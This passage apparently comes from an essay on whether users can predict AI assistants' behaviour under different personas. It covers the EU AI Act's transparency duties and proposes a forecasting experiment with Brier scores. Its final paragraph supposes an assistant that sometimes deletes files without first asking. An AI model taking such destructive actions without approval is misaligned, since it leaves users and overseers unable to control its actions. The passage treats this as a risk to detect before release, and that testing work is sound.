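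The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do address predictability. They require providers to let overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations, and Article 13 also requires instructions that include the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. Such instructions are close to a published failure pattern. But these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and most everyday assistants are not high-risk systems. None of the rules requires a developer to check whether users' forecasts are correct.

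### A forecasting test before release

A developer could find out with an experiment that combines existing methods. The developer would first collect a system's answers to a few hundred realistic requests and establish which were right. An editor or another model would then rewrite each answer in two personas, such as a warm one called Alex and a plain one without a name. Independent readers would check that both versions made the same claims with the same degree of doubt, because dropping a "probably" makes an answer sound more certain.

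Each participant would see one persona, chosen at random. They would read perhaps 20 sample conversations, some with a note on whether the answer was right, and then estimate the probability that the system would succeed in each of 40 new cases. They would earn more money for a better Brier score. The new cases should include tasks that look easy, tasks that look hard, and requests that test a limit, such as whether the system can finish a job overnight. Both groups would forecast the same cases with the same answers, so only the persona could explain a systematic difference between their forecasts.

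Suppose the system succeeds in 70% of cases, and participants forecast 85% on average with Alex and 75% with the plain persona. If everyone gave the average forecast every time, the expected scores would be

Alex: 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.85 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.233

Plain persona: 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.75 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.213

The plain persona is better by 0.02. If participants' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, the developer would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

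However, the plain persona might have scored better only because it made people pessimistic, which might also explain the black box result. The developer can check this by adding a set of cases in which the system succeeds 90% of the time. If participants made the same forecasts, Alex would score about 0.093 and the plain persona 0.113, so Alex would have the better score. If a persona helps people tell where the system succeeds, it should score better on both sets, and participants should give higher probabilities to the cases the system gets right than to those it gets wrong.

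Using the same answers for both personas isolates the effect of presentation, but a released product won't give the same answers under both. The training or instructions that produce a persona can also change what the system answers, so the developer should repeat the test with each persona's own answers. If users predict a persona well in the first test but badly in the second, rewriting its style would not solve the problem.

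The test would also miss most rare departures from the persona. If a system acts out of character in 1% of cases, a random set of 40 cases has about a 67% chance (0.99 to the power of 40) of containing no example. Developers can deliberately add some departures they have found in their own safety tests and score them separately. If nearly everyone is 95% sure that the assistant will ask before it deletes a file, and it sometimes doesn't, the developer knows to add a warning or an approval step there before release.
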